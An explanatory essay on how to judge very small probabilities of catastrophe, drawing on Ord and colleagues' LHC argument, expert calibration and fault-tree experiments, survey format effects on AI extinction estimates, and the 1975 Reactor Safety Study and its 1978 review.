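Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to find the risk acceptable, rather than calculating a probability of disaster. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If no experiment should carry more than 1,000 expected deaths, then P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to set it that low, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

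Ord's own estimate of the chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, according to a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. That amounts to between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but this is almost no evidence against Ord's estimate, because even a 1 in 10,000 risk gave the Earth a 99.99% chance of surviving.

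### What to believe if the argument fails

The overall probability of catastrophe depends largely on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table varies only this probability, keeping the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
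| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The overall probability ranges over six orders of magnitude even though the report and its reliability stay the same. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what this number should be. So a reader who distrusts a calculated one in a billion has to replace it with their own judgment, and the method gives them no way to check whether that judgment is good.

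In his 2010 blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander suggests that you should return to your prior probability if an argument is flawed. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it should be much lower, because programmers write bugs and website staff mix up candidates more often than once in a billion times. If the model is worthless, you should go back to the probability you had before you saw it, which is about 50% for a two-way race.

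An argument you trust 99% can therefore lower your probability by at most a factor of 100. To reach one in a million this way, you must have started at 1 in 10,000 or lower. Someone who starts at 5% can't get below 1 in 2,000. Alexander's rule is only approximate, because finding a flaw in the argument can itself be evidence about the risk. If capable people have tried hard to prove a system safe and failed, for example, the system is probably more dangerous than you first thought.

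In the case of AI, people disagree most about the starting point, which is the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the panel from the earlier example supports its one in a million with a fault tree, and two readers each give a 1 in 100 chance that the tree leaves out an important route to catastrophe. If the first reader thinks a catastrophe would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000, their total is about 11 in a million. If the second thinks it would be 1 in 10, their total is about 1 in 1,000. Both readers can agree with every number in the fault tree. If the panel gave only a figure, they would have no tree to inspect.

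### The worst case for a confident expert

Software engineers arrived at a similar formula when they tried to turn an expert's confidence into a usable number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how British nuclear experts assessed software that formed part of the Sizewell B reactor's protection system. The software's original target was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. At one stage, they seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that as true. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this is ever legitimate.

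Take an expert who is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and who is unwilling to say more. In general, let the expert have confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. Many different beliefs fit that statement. The most pessimistic puts all of the confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt at 1, meaning that the system is certain to fail. The overall probability of failure is the average of the two, weighted by how much belief each one gets:

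(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + (1 − x)y

For this expert, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the result is 0.010099, or about 1%. The claimed 1 in 10,000 contributes only about a hundredth of that total. The calculation uses Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X | not A) set to 1.

Since (1 − x)y can't be negative, the total is never smaller than x. An expert who wants to guarantee a failure probability of one in a million can therefore have at most one in a million of doubt, so even an expert who says that the system can't fail at all needs to be 99.9999% sure of it. If the claim is one in ten million, the required confidence is 99.99991%. The Sizewell reasoning is only slightly less demanding, since treating 1 in 1,000 as true on the strength of a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes 99.91% confidence.

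The same arithmetic applies to AI safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. A reviewer who was 99% confident in that claim, and had no estimate of the risk if it was wrong, could conclude only that the chance of harm was at most about 1 in 100. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses making a weaker claim in order to have more confidence in it, but the risk stated in the claim and the probability that the claim is wrong must each still be no higher than the risk developers hope to demonstrate.

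Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. A few successful tests improve it a lot, because a system that has worked even once isn't certain to fail. If an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, the bound is about 1 in 95 before testing and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. Further tests never bring it below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert says more about their beliefs, for example that the software might be free of faults.

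Such tests are slow for a yearly risk of catastrophe, because each "demand" is a year of deployment. The quicker way to avoid assuming the worst case is to specify what the remaining doubt consists of. One panellist in the earlier example assigned the last 1% to a rate of 1 in 10,000, which kept the total at 1.1 in a million. This total depends on another extreme probability that nobody has measured.

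### Mangano's complaint

Ord presented the argument at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Mangano, co-author of the black-hole paper, was there to explain that the LHC was safe, and objected furiously. According to Reason, he said he could "apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything". Ord replied that the analysis applied only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival, but he couldn't name another example when Reason's correspondent asked for one.

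The 1 in 1,000 figure is the probability of a flaw, which has to be multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw. If it were the probability of disaster, Mangano would clearly be right, because a thousand new experiments would be expected to destroy the world about once, and scientists have carried out far more than a thousand. Reason had to print a correction because it confused the probability of a flaw with the probability of disaster in its headline.

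A more careful version of the complaint is that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so disaster is just as likely if you don't drop it, and the two risks cancel. The LHC is different because physicists had published theories in which it makes black holes.

This reply seems right about pencils, but someone has to decide which mechanisms are plausible. Sandberg struggled with this in a blog post, *It is hard not to write satire* (2008), after physicists wrote a paper to rebut the idea that the LHC's liquid helium might explode. He thought worries about black holes deserved an answer, unlike worries about killer tomatoes. He found divine punishment harder to judge, since billions of people believe in gods, far more than believe in extra dimensions. He concluded that when the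 stakes are global, we have no rational way to tell which of the countless barely possible risks we can safely ignore.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to taking AI risk seriously. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can demand almost anything by threatening a big enough disaster, however improbable. The paper dismisses the objection because the probabilities that people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good reply for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, but it doesn't help an advocate who multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by eight billion lives.

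### Whether a flaw makes the risk higher

A mistake could just as well have made the report's estimate too high, but Ord and colleagues respond that nearly every other value is larger than an estimate of one in a billion. The same doubt lowers an estimate close to certainty, so the argument also counts against people who are sure that AI will cause a catastrophe.

The direction of the correction is therefore clear, but its size isn't. Suppose an argument puts a probability at 1 in a billion and, if flawed, is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or too low. If it is flawed, the true probability is 1 in a trillion or 1 in a million, which averages to about 1 in 2 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the overall probability rises to only 1.5 in a billion. Ord and colleagues' thousandfold increase requires flawed arguments to understate the risk by a factor of a million on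 average.

Errors that large are possible because a modest error in the physics can produce an enormous error in a probability. Castle Bravo's yield was only two to four times the prediction. But if the designers had calculated the chance of exceeding 14 megatons, their model would presumably have given a tiny probability for something that was bound to happen.

The history of collider safety arguments, however, suggests that P(X | not A) was low. The arguments had flaws, which supports a high P(not A), but the conclusion still held each time somebody repaired them, and Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was even stricter than the one for strangelets. Johnson thinks this pattern could equally be a sign that the researchers knew what answer they wanted. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one of CERN's leading theorists told an interviewer in 2010 that the safety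 reviews were a "foregone conclusion".

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one in a billion then becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Tiny probabilities that survive the objection

In the same post, Alexander explains why you shouldn't raise your estimate of someone's chance of winning a lottery just because you might have misunderstood how lotteries work. If Bob is one of a billion entrants, his chance is one in a billion before you know anything else. The draw may be rigged, but you have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. If your reasoning is wrong, you fall back on a prior that was already tiny, so your estimate doesn't change.

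The situation is different when an argument has to move you from a moderate probability to a tiny one. Alexander's extreme example is a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 against a living cell assembling by chance. The arithmetic may well be correct, but the creationist mistakenly treated the result as the probability that life arose without God, when it applied only to one very specific way of assembling a cell at random.

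A one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe is quite different from the odds of winning a lottery, because nobody has divided the future into a million equally likely outcomes of which only one is catastrophic. Someone could still start from a low prior because almost no new technology has killed a million people in a year, but they would have to argue that AI should be grouped with the technologies that haven't.

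*Advancing Certainty* describes a community so afraid of overconfidence that it overcorrects. As a typical example, it quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Alexander disagreed with the paper, partly because he expected more of today's physics to turn out wrong. In a comment, *I’ve got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, he proposed that the two of them answer many factual questions, such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean, and compare logarithmic scores. That would show who is better at being 99% sure, but showing that someone is wrong no more than once in a million times would take about three million questions without a mistake. Skill at geography questions also might not carry over to judgments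 about colliders or AI.

### Combining independent arguments

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Sandberg counted about seven independent reasons why the LHC's helium couldn't explode. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are wrong is 10⁻²¹. At 1 in 100 each, it is 10⁻¹⁴.

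Giddings and Mangano's paper gives a series of arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones fail. Several theories all predict that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they should at least keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, then either they grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or they would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure and consider the combined argument much stronger than any of its parts.

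But arguments can fail together, just as safeguards can. If the second argument is flawed in one out of ten cases where the first is flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Arguments from the same people, using the same physics, are likely to share some mistakes.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and derive the result from different theories and models. They also suggest having a "red" team demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it, and checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. They think such measures could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. How much these measures would help an AI developer depends on what the teams have in common. A second team that reruns the developer's fault tree should catch arithmetic errors, but if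 it uses the same tests and the same list of possible accidents, it will miss whatever the first team left out.

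## Experiments on how people judge very small probabilities

Under Bishop and colleagues' cautious rule, an expert who wants to guarantee a failure probability of one in a million must be at least 99.9999% sure of the claim behind it. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they feel that sure. They showed 66 people pairs of causes of death, such as homicide and suicide, and asked which kills more Americans and what the odds were that their answer was right. In another experiment, 42 people did the same with general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. The psychologists first published the results in 1977 and reported them again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

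| Stated odds of being right | Chance of a mistake at those odds | Actual mistakes, causes of death | Actual mistakes, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 34% | 26% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 20% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 12% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% | 10% | 6% |

When people gave odds of 3 to 1 that an answer was right, they were about as accurate as they thought. At odds of a million to one or more, they got about 16 of 157 answers wrong on causes of death and about 22 of 360 wrong on general knowledge. The odds were slightly informative, since people made fewer mistakes at higher odds. But the error rate at a million to one was still about a third of the rate at 100 to 1, even though the odds were ten thousand times higher.

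Instruction helped only a little. In another experiment, 40 people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration before they judged the causes of death. They gave odds of at least 50 to 1 less often than the first group, but 17% of the answers given those odds were still wrong. To check that people meant the odds they gave, the researchers also offered a bet. A participant would pay a dollar for every wrong answer at odds of at least 50 to 1, and would win a dollar each time the experimenter drew a red chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones. Anyone whose odds were accurate should have broken even or made money. Most participants were eager to play, and they lost so much that the researchers gave the money back.

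The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, learns within a day whether it rained. A panel that estimates one-in-a-million risks gets almost no feedback.

### Estimating how many people die of what

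The pairs in the odds experiment came from a larger project on how well people know the frequencies of deadly events. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered among the best-informed citizens in town. Participants picked the more common cause in each pair and estimated how many times more common it was.

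The students picked the more common cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but there were exceptions. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, yet only 37% of the students chose it. Estimates of the ratio between the two causes were much less accurate. Strokes killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, and 96% of the students knew that strokes killed more, but their average estimate of the ratio was 106, almost a thousand times too small.

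In another experiment, 74 students directly estimated how many deaths each cause produced per year. To give them a starting point, the researchers told one group that electrocution killed 1,000 Americans a year and the other that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. The table shows the geometric mean of the estimates for some of the causes. A few extreme answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean.

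| Cause | Yearly probability | Actual deaths | Estimate, group told 1,000 | Estimate, group told 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 88 | 379 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million | 107 | 64 | 128 |
| Flood | 1 in a million | 205 | 627 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1 in 109,000 | 1,886 | 333 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 1 in 5,300 | 38,950 | 1,019 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 1 in 280 | 738,000 | 21,503 | 25,900 |

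People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so their estimates covered too narrow a range. Actual deaths ranged from 1 for vitamin poisoning to 1.7 million for all diseases, but the highest average estimate was only about 7,000 times the lowest in one group and 2,300 times the lowest in the other.

The students were quite accurate near one in a million. Their estimates were three or four times too high for floods and within a factor of two for lightning, which would be accurate enough for most arguments about AI. But unlike the panel, they knew the true figure for another cause of death and were judging events that kill people every year. These results are also averages, and individual estimates varied widely.

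Participants ranked the causes of death more accurately than they estimated the number of deaths. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the average estimates and the actual deaths was about 0.9. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the causes differ so much in frequency that someone who knew only that botulism is rarer than cancer would also get a high correlation. An earlier study they cite, with only five participants, similarly found that people ranked accidents and crimes by frequency fairly well but estimated absolute frequencies poorly.

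Estimates for some causes of death were much further off than the causes' frequency alone would explain. Participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes and floods and underestimated deaths from asthma, diabetes and tuberculosis. They also underestimated homicides, but by less than other causes that are about as common. The researchers suspected availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers they checked ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Warning people about this bias made almost no difference. In one test, students saw the average answers to 19 badly judged pairs and tried to improve on them. Those who first read an explanation of the bias got closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

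Availability could push a judgment about AI catastrophe either way, because most people can easily picture an AI disaster from films but nobody remembers a real one. Slovic and colleagues think that just discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, and describe how biologists came to regret telling the public about hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering. But they also quote a study of people living on flood plains, who found it hard to imagine a flood bigger than any they had seen.

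### Why rare events look overestimated in one study and underestimated in another

The two sets of experiments seem to show opposite biases. People who estimated deaths overestimated those from rare causes, whereas people who stated odds greatly underestimated the probability that they were wrong. People may, to some extent, exaggerate rare dangers in the world and ignore rare errors in their own thinking, but part of the contrast could also come from how the researchers sorted the answers.

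Suppose a panel judges 1,000 risks. For 900 of them the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and for the other 100 it is one in a million. The panel puts 90% of each group in the right category and the rest in the wrong one. A researcher who looks at the 100 risks that are truly one in a million finds that the panel rated 90 of them correctly and 10 of them at 1 in 10,000. The average rating is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 11 in a million

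so the panel seems to overestimate rare risks elevenfold. Another researcher looks at the risks that the panel rated at one in a million. There are 180 of them, because the 90 correct ratings come with 90 mistakes from the larger group. Their average true probability is

(90 × 1 + 90 × 100) ÷ 180 ≈ 50 in a million

so the panel seems to underestimate them fiftyfold. Both researchers are right about the same panel.

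The death estimates resemble the first calculation, since the researchers started from the true frequency and looked at what people said. The odds experiment resembles the second, which starts from what people said. A company that receives a figure of one in a million likewise knows the rating but not the true probability, so it can't assume the figure is too high just because people overestimate rare causes of death. The problem gets worse as the number of ordinary, moderately dangerous systems that the panel could misjudge increases.

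### Branches missing from a fault tree

An analyst can split an event into parts, as in a fault tree, instead of asking for one number. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when parts are missing. They drew a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 failures and divided them among the branches. For other groups, the researchers removed three of the six main branches without saying so.

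The 93 people who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". They put another 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief, the branches the researchers cut from one of the shorter trees. The 29 people who saw that shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. For the other short tree, which 26 people saw, the figure should have been 61% but was 23%. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

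The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics with the full tree gave the last category 6%, so those with the short tree should have given it 44%. They gave it 22%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as ordinary people, which seems a bit harsh because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into the last category, compared with about a sixth for the non-experts who saw the same tree. Still, the mechanics overlooked most of what was missing.

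In this experiment, the missing branches accounted for at most about half of the failures, so leaving them out would make the total too low by a factor of only about two. That error would hardly matter to an argument about a one-in-a-million probability. But when a probability is very small, a single missing branch can be a thousand times more likely than everything on the diagram combined. The experiment shows that reviewers may not notice missing branches, but it can't show how large the resulting error would be in such a case.

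### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description, or hypothesis, has a degree of support, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H compared with an alternative A is

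P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event. The longer description brings more examples to mind, so it usually gets more support and a higher probability. The theory calls this unpacking. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect and lowers the probability of H.

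Suppose a panel's support for a catastrophe is 1 and its support for no catastrophe is 999,999, so it judges the probability of catastrophe to be one in a million. Someone then asks the panel to consider a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic, a loss of control over weapons, and anything else. If each item brings to mind reasons worth one unit of support, the total support for catastrophe rises to 4 and the judged probability to about four in a million, even though the panel has learned nothing new about the system.

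Unpacking can correct an estimate, by reminding people of routes they had overlooked, or inflate it. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. The average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%, so some must have been too high. Because the digit was random, people can't have raised their estimates on the assumption that the experimenter mentioned a possibility for a reason. *Support Theory* reports that estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Asking a panel how many of a million systems would cause a catastrophe might therefore make its answers more consistent, although it wouldn't show that they were accurate.

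The theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them. A company that asks one panel for the chance of a catastrophe and another for the chance of avoiding it could get two answers that don't add up to 100%.

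### The unlikelihood effect

Splitting an event into parts can also make it seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found this in 13 experiments, reported in 2023, and called it the unlikelihood effect. In one experiment, people read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. Some participants learned that one species of flea was responsible. Others read a list of seven species, each with a probability of around 8%, adding up to the same 58%. Those who saw the list thought the infection was less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small numbers make people think about how unlikely something is.

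Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, re-analysed the original data and found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. Most people who saw the list gave answers near the right value, but a small group pulled down the average with very low ones. Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people (192 analysed) and asked them to explain their answers. The effect was large among participants who didn't mention the 58% and absent among those who did. Some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them, which gives about 8%. In some of the original experiments, the people who saw the list never saw the total. When Ingendahl and colleagues checked that people remembered the total, drew them a diagram or had them practise the arithmetic first, the effect shrank and sometimes disappeared.

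These results don't contradict support theory, because the tasks are different. In support theory's experiments, people estimate the probabilities themselves, and naming more possibilities gives them more to think about. In the flea experiments, they are given the probabilities and have to combine them. A panel that draws up a fault tree has to estimate probabilities, so it may give too much weight to a long list of possible accidents. An executive who reads the finished tree may see twenty small numbers and forget to add them up. However, an event with a 58% probability isn't rare, and averaging twenty numbers instead of adding them makes the total twenty times too low. That is a serious error, but much smaller than some of those caused by the form of the question.

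### Deaths per 100,000 or survivors per death

Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups of people how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die of it. Another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. Both estimates express the same death rate, and the researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000.

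| Condition | Asked for deaths per 100,000 | Asked for survivors per death | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 26 | 1 |
| Asthma | 155 | 14 | 33 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 52 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 31 | 2,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 131 | 16,250 |

For all 13 conditions in the experiment, people who estimated survivors per death implied a lower death rate than people who used the other format, by a factor of 2 to 200. Neither format was always more accurate. Asking about survivors gave the more accurate answer for influenza, but its answer for heart attacks was off by a factor of more than 100. The format also changed how risks ranked, since people judged car accidents far deadlier than diabetes in one format and less deadly in the other. The usual hope that people can at least rank risks therefore depends on asking about all of them in the same format, and perhaps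 on choosing the right one.

One possible remedy is a risk ladder, which lists familiar hazards from most to least likely so that people can see where a new one belongs. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies of this idea. Participants estimated the probability of unlikely hazards in different formats, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected the size of their estimates, and neither a ladder nor a shorter set of comparison risks reduced that effect. The comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they didn't make people's estimates agree any better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

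### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

After running a tournament on forecasting humanity's long-term risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for similar forecasts. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, and their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

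The first AI figure is 600,000 times the second. With eight billion people alive, 2% amounts to 160 million expected deaths and 1 in 30 million to about 270. People could cite the first survey as evidence that the public considers AI an urgent danger, or the second as evidence that the public considers the danger negligible. If respondents had a definite belief at all, at least one of the figures must be far from it.

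AI's share of the median extinction risk changed very little, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. People apparently had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers but not of how likely any of them is. These are medians, so they don't show that individuals kept the ratio steady.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. The risk-ladder studies suggest that both could have contributed, because the format had a strong effect there even when people saw comparisons, and the comparisons lowered the highest estimates of rare events. A better experiment would use four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group of each kind would see the examples. Varying the examples would also help, since a list of dice rolls and car accidents might produce a very different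 answer from one with lightning and future presidents.

The institute didn't ask the "1 in X" question of the experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) in its tournament. Their median estimates for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38% respectively. One of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If changing the format lowered the experts' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

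### Why the answers move, and whether experts' answers would

The most familiar explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in front of them and adjust it too little. The students who estimated deaths gave higher numbers for most causes when the researchers had given them a starting figure of 50,000 instead of 1,000. But that fiftyfold difference changed their average estimates by a factor of about five at most, which is far smaller than a factor of 600,000. Anchoring may well be stronger when people know less, and students have some idea of how many people die of asthma but almost nothing to go on for human extinction. If anchoring is the explanation, experts should be less affected by it the more evidence they have of their own. An asthma specialist would barely change an estimate of asthma deaths in response to an anchor, but a specialist in AI might know a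 lot about AI and still have very little evidence about the probability of extinction.

Another possibility is that people avoid the ends of a scale. Expressing 1 in 30 million as a percentage means writing 0.0000033%, and many people would rather write 1%. Lichtenstein and colleagues considered a version of this explanation for their own results and rejected it. They had given other students the same task with pairs of common and uncommon English words instead of causes of death. Those students readily used large ratios and didn't underestimate even the biggest, which ran into the thousands. A dislike of decimals also doesn't fully explain the first survey. The median there was 2%, so at least half of the participants passed over 1%, which is just as easy to write. For experts, who write small numbers all the time, this problem should be the easiest to fix. Their percentages would be somewhat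 too high whenever they believe the risk is far below 1%, and a format with more room for small values would let them report that belief.

Another possibility is that people had no number in mind. They may have believed that extinction was possible but very unlikely, then picked a figure that sounded right. A 0.1% chance sounds small, while the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 sounds fairly large. Percentages usually describe things like elections and rain, whereas "1 in X" brings to mind lotteries and lightning, so the same belief could become 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. This explanation fits the second survey quite well. It would also account for the stable comparison between AI and other dangers, because people who think one thing is less likely than another can say so in any format.

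This explanation is the most worrying one for experts, because knowledge of the subject doesn't protect against it. An expert who has calculated a probability from failure rates will give the same answer in both formats, apart from slips in arithmetic, but one who is translating an impression into a number may not, however strong their views. Even a long-held number may depend on the format, since people who discuss AI risk mostly use percentages and may have formed their estimates that way. An organiser can easily check whether the format matters by asking half of the panel for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X". If the two halves differ by several orders of magnitude, the panel's figure of one in a million depends mainly on which half the company quotes.

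## What happened to small-probability estimates in nuclear power, spaceflight and geology

A panel can estimate how often fairly common events happen and calculate a very small probability from those estimates, rather than judging it directly. Nuclear engineers have worked this way for half a century, and reactors have now run long enough to check some of the results.

Suppose an accident can happen only if four safeguards fail together, and each fails 1 time in 32. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is

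(1/32)⁴ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. But suppose that 1% of the time a shared condition, such as a flood or a power cut, makes each safeguard fail half the time. The probability is then

0.99 × (1/32)⁴ + 0.01 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.000626

or about 6 in 10,000, more than 600 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared condition. Testing the safeguards one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because each now fails 1 time in 28 instead of 1 in 32. Testing them in pairs works better. If they were independent, two such safeguards would fail together about once in 770 trials, and here they do so about once in 290. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would only halve the total.

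In some of the worst incidents in nuclear power, a single event disabled several safeguards at once. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the control cables of several cooling systems. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted.

### The Reactor Safety Study

For the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a team of 60 under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years estimating how often a reactor core would melt. They had little direct evidence, because commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years and none had melted. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper limit on the melt rate of about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

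The team used event trees to trace thousands of paths from a first mishap, such as a burst pipe, to a melted core. It used fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, pipes and valves and about mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. Adding up the probabilities of the paths gave an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 either way, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

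The study's smallest probabilities came from further multiplication. A melt kills many people quickly only if a lot of radioactivity escapes and the wind carries it towards a populated area, so the team worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. An accident with at least ten early deaths had a probability of about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year. The largest accident, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about 1 in a billion, which is the chance of a melt multiplied by a 1 in 50,000 chance that the release, weather and population are all close to their worst.

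### The 1978 review

After a congressman complained about the study's summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had handled common-cause failures poorly, and the reviewers didn't believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. On the other hand, it didn't account for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it often used cautious values. The reviewers were sure only that a factor of 5 understated the uncertainty, and they couldn't say by how much.

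Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about 1 time in 10,000, so three independent failures would have a probability of one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures had a cause that disabled all three, the probability would be one in a million. The study treated these figures as a lower and an upper limit and took their geometric mean:

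√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 in 10 million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower limit was absurd and saw no reason to assume the true value lay halfway between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale.

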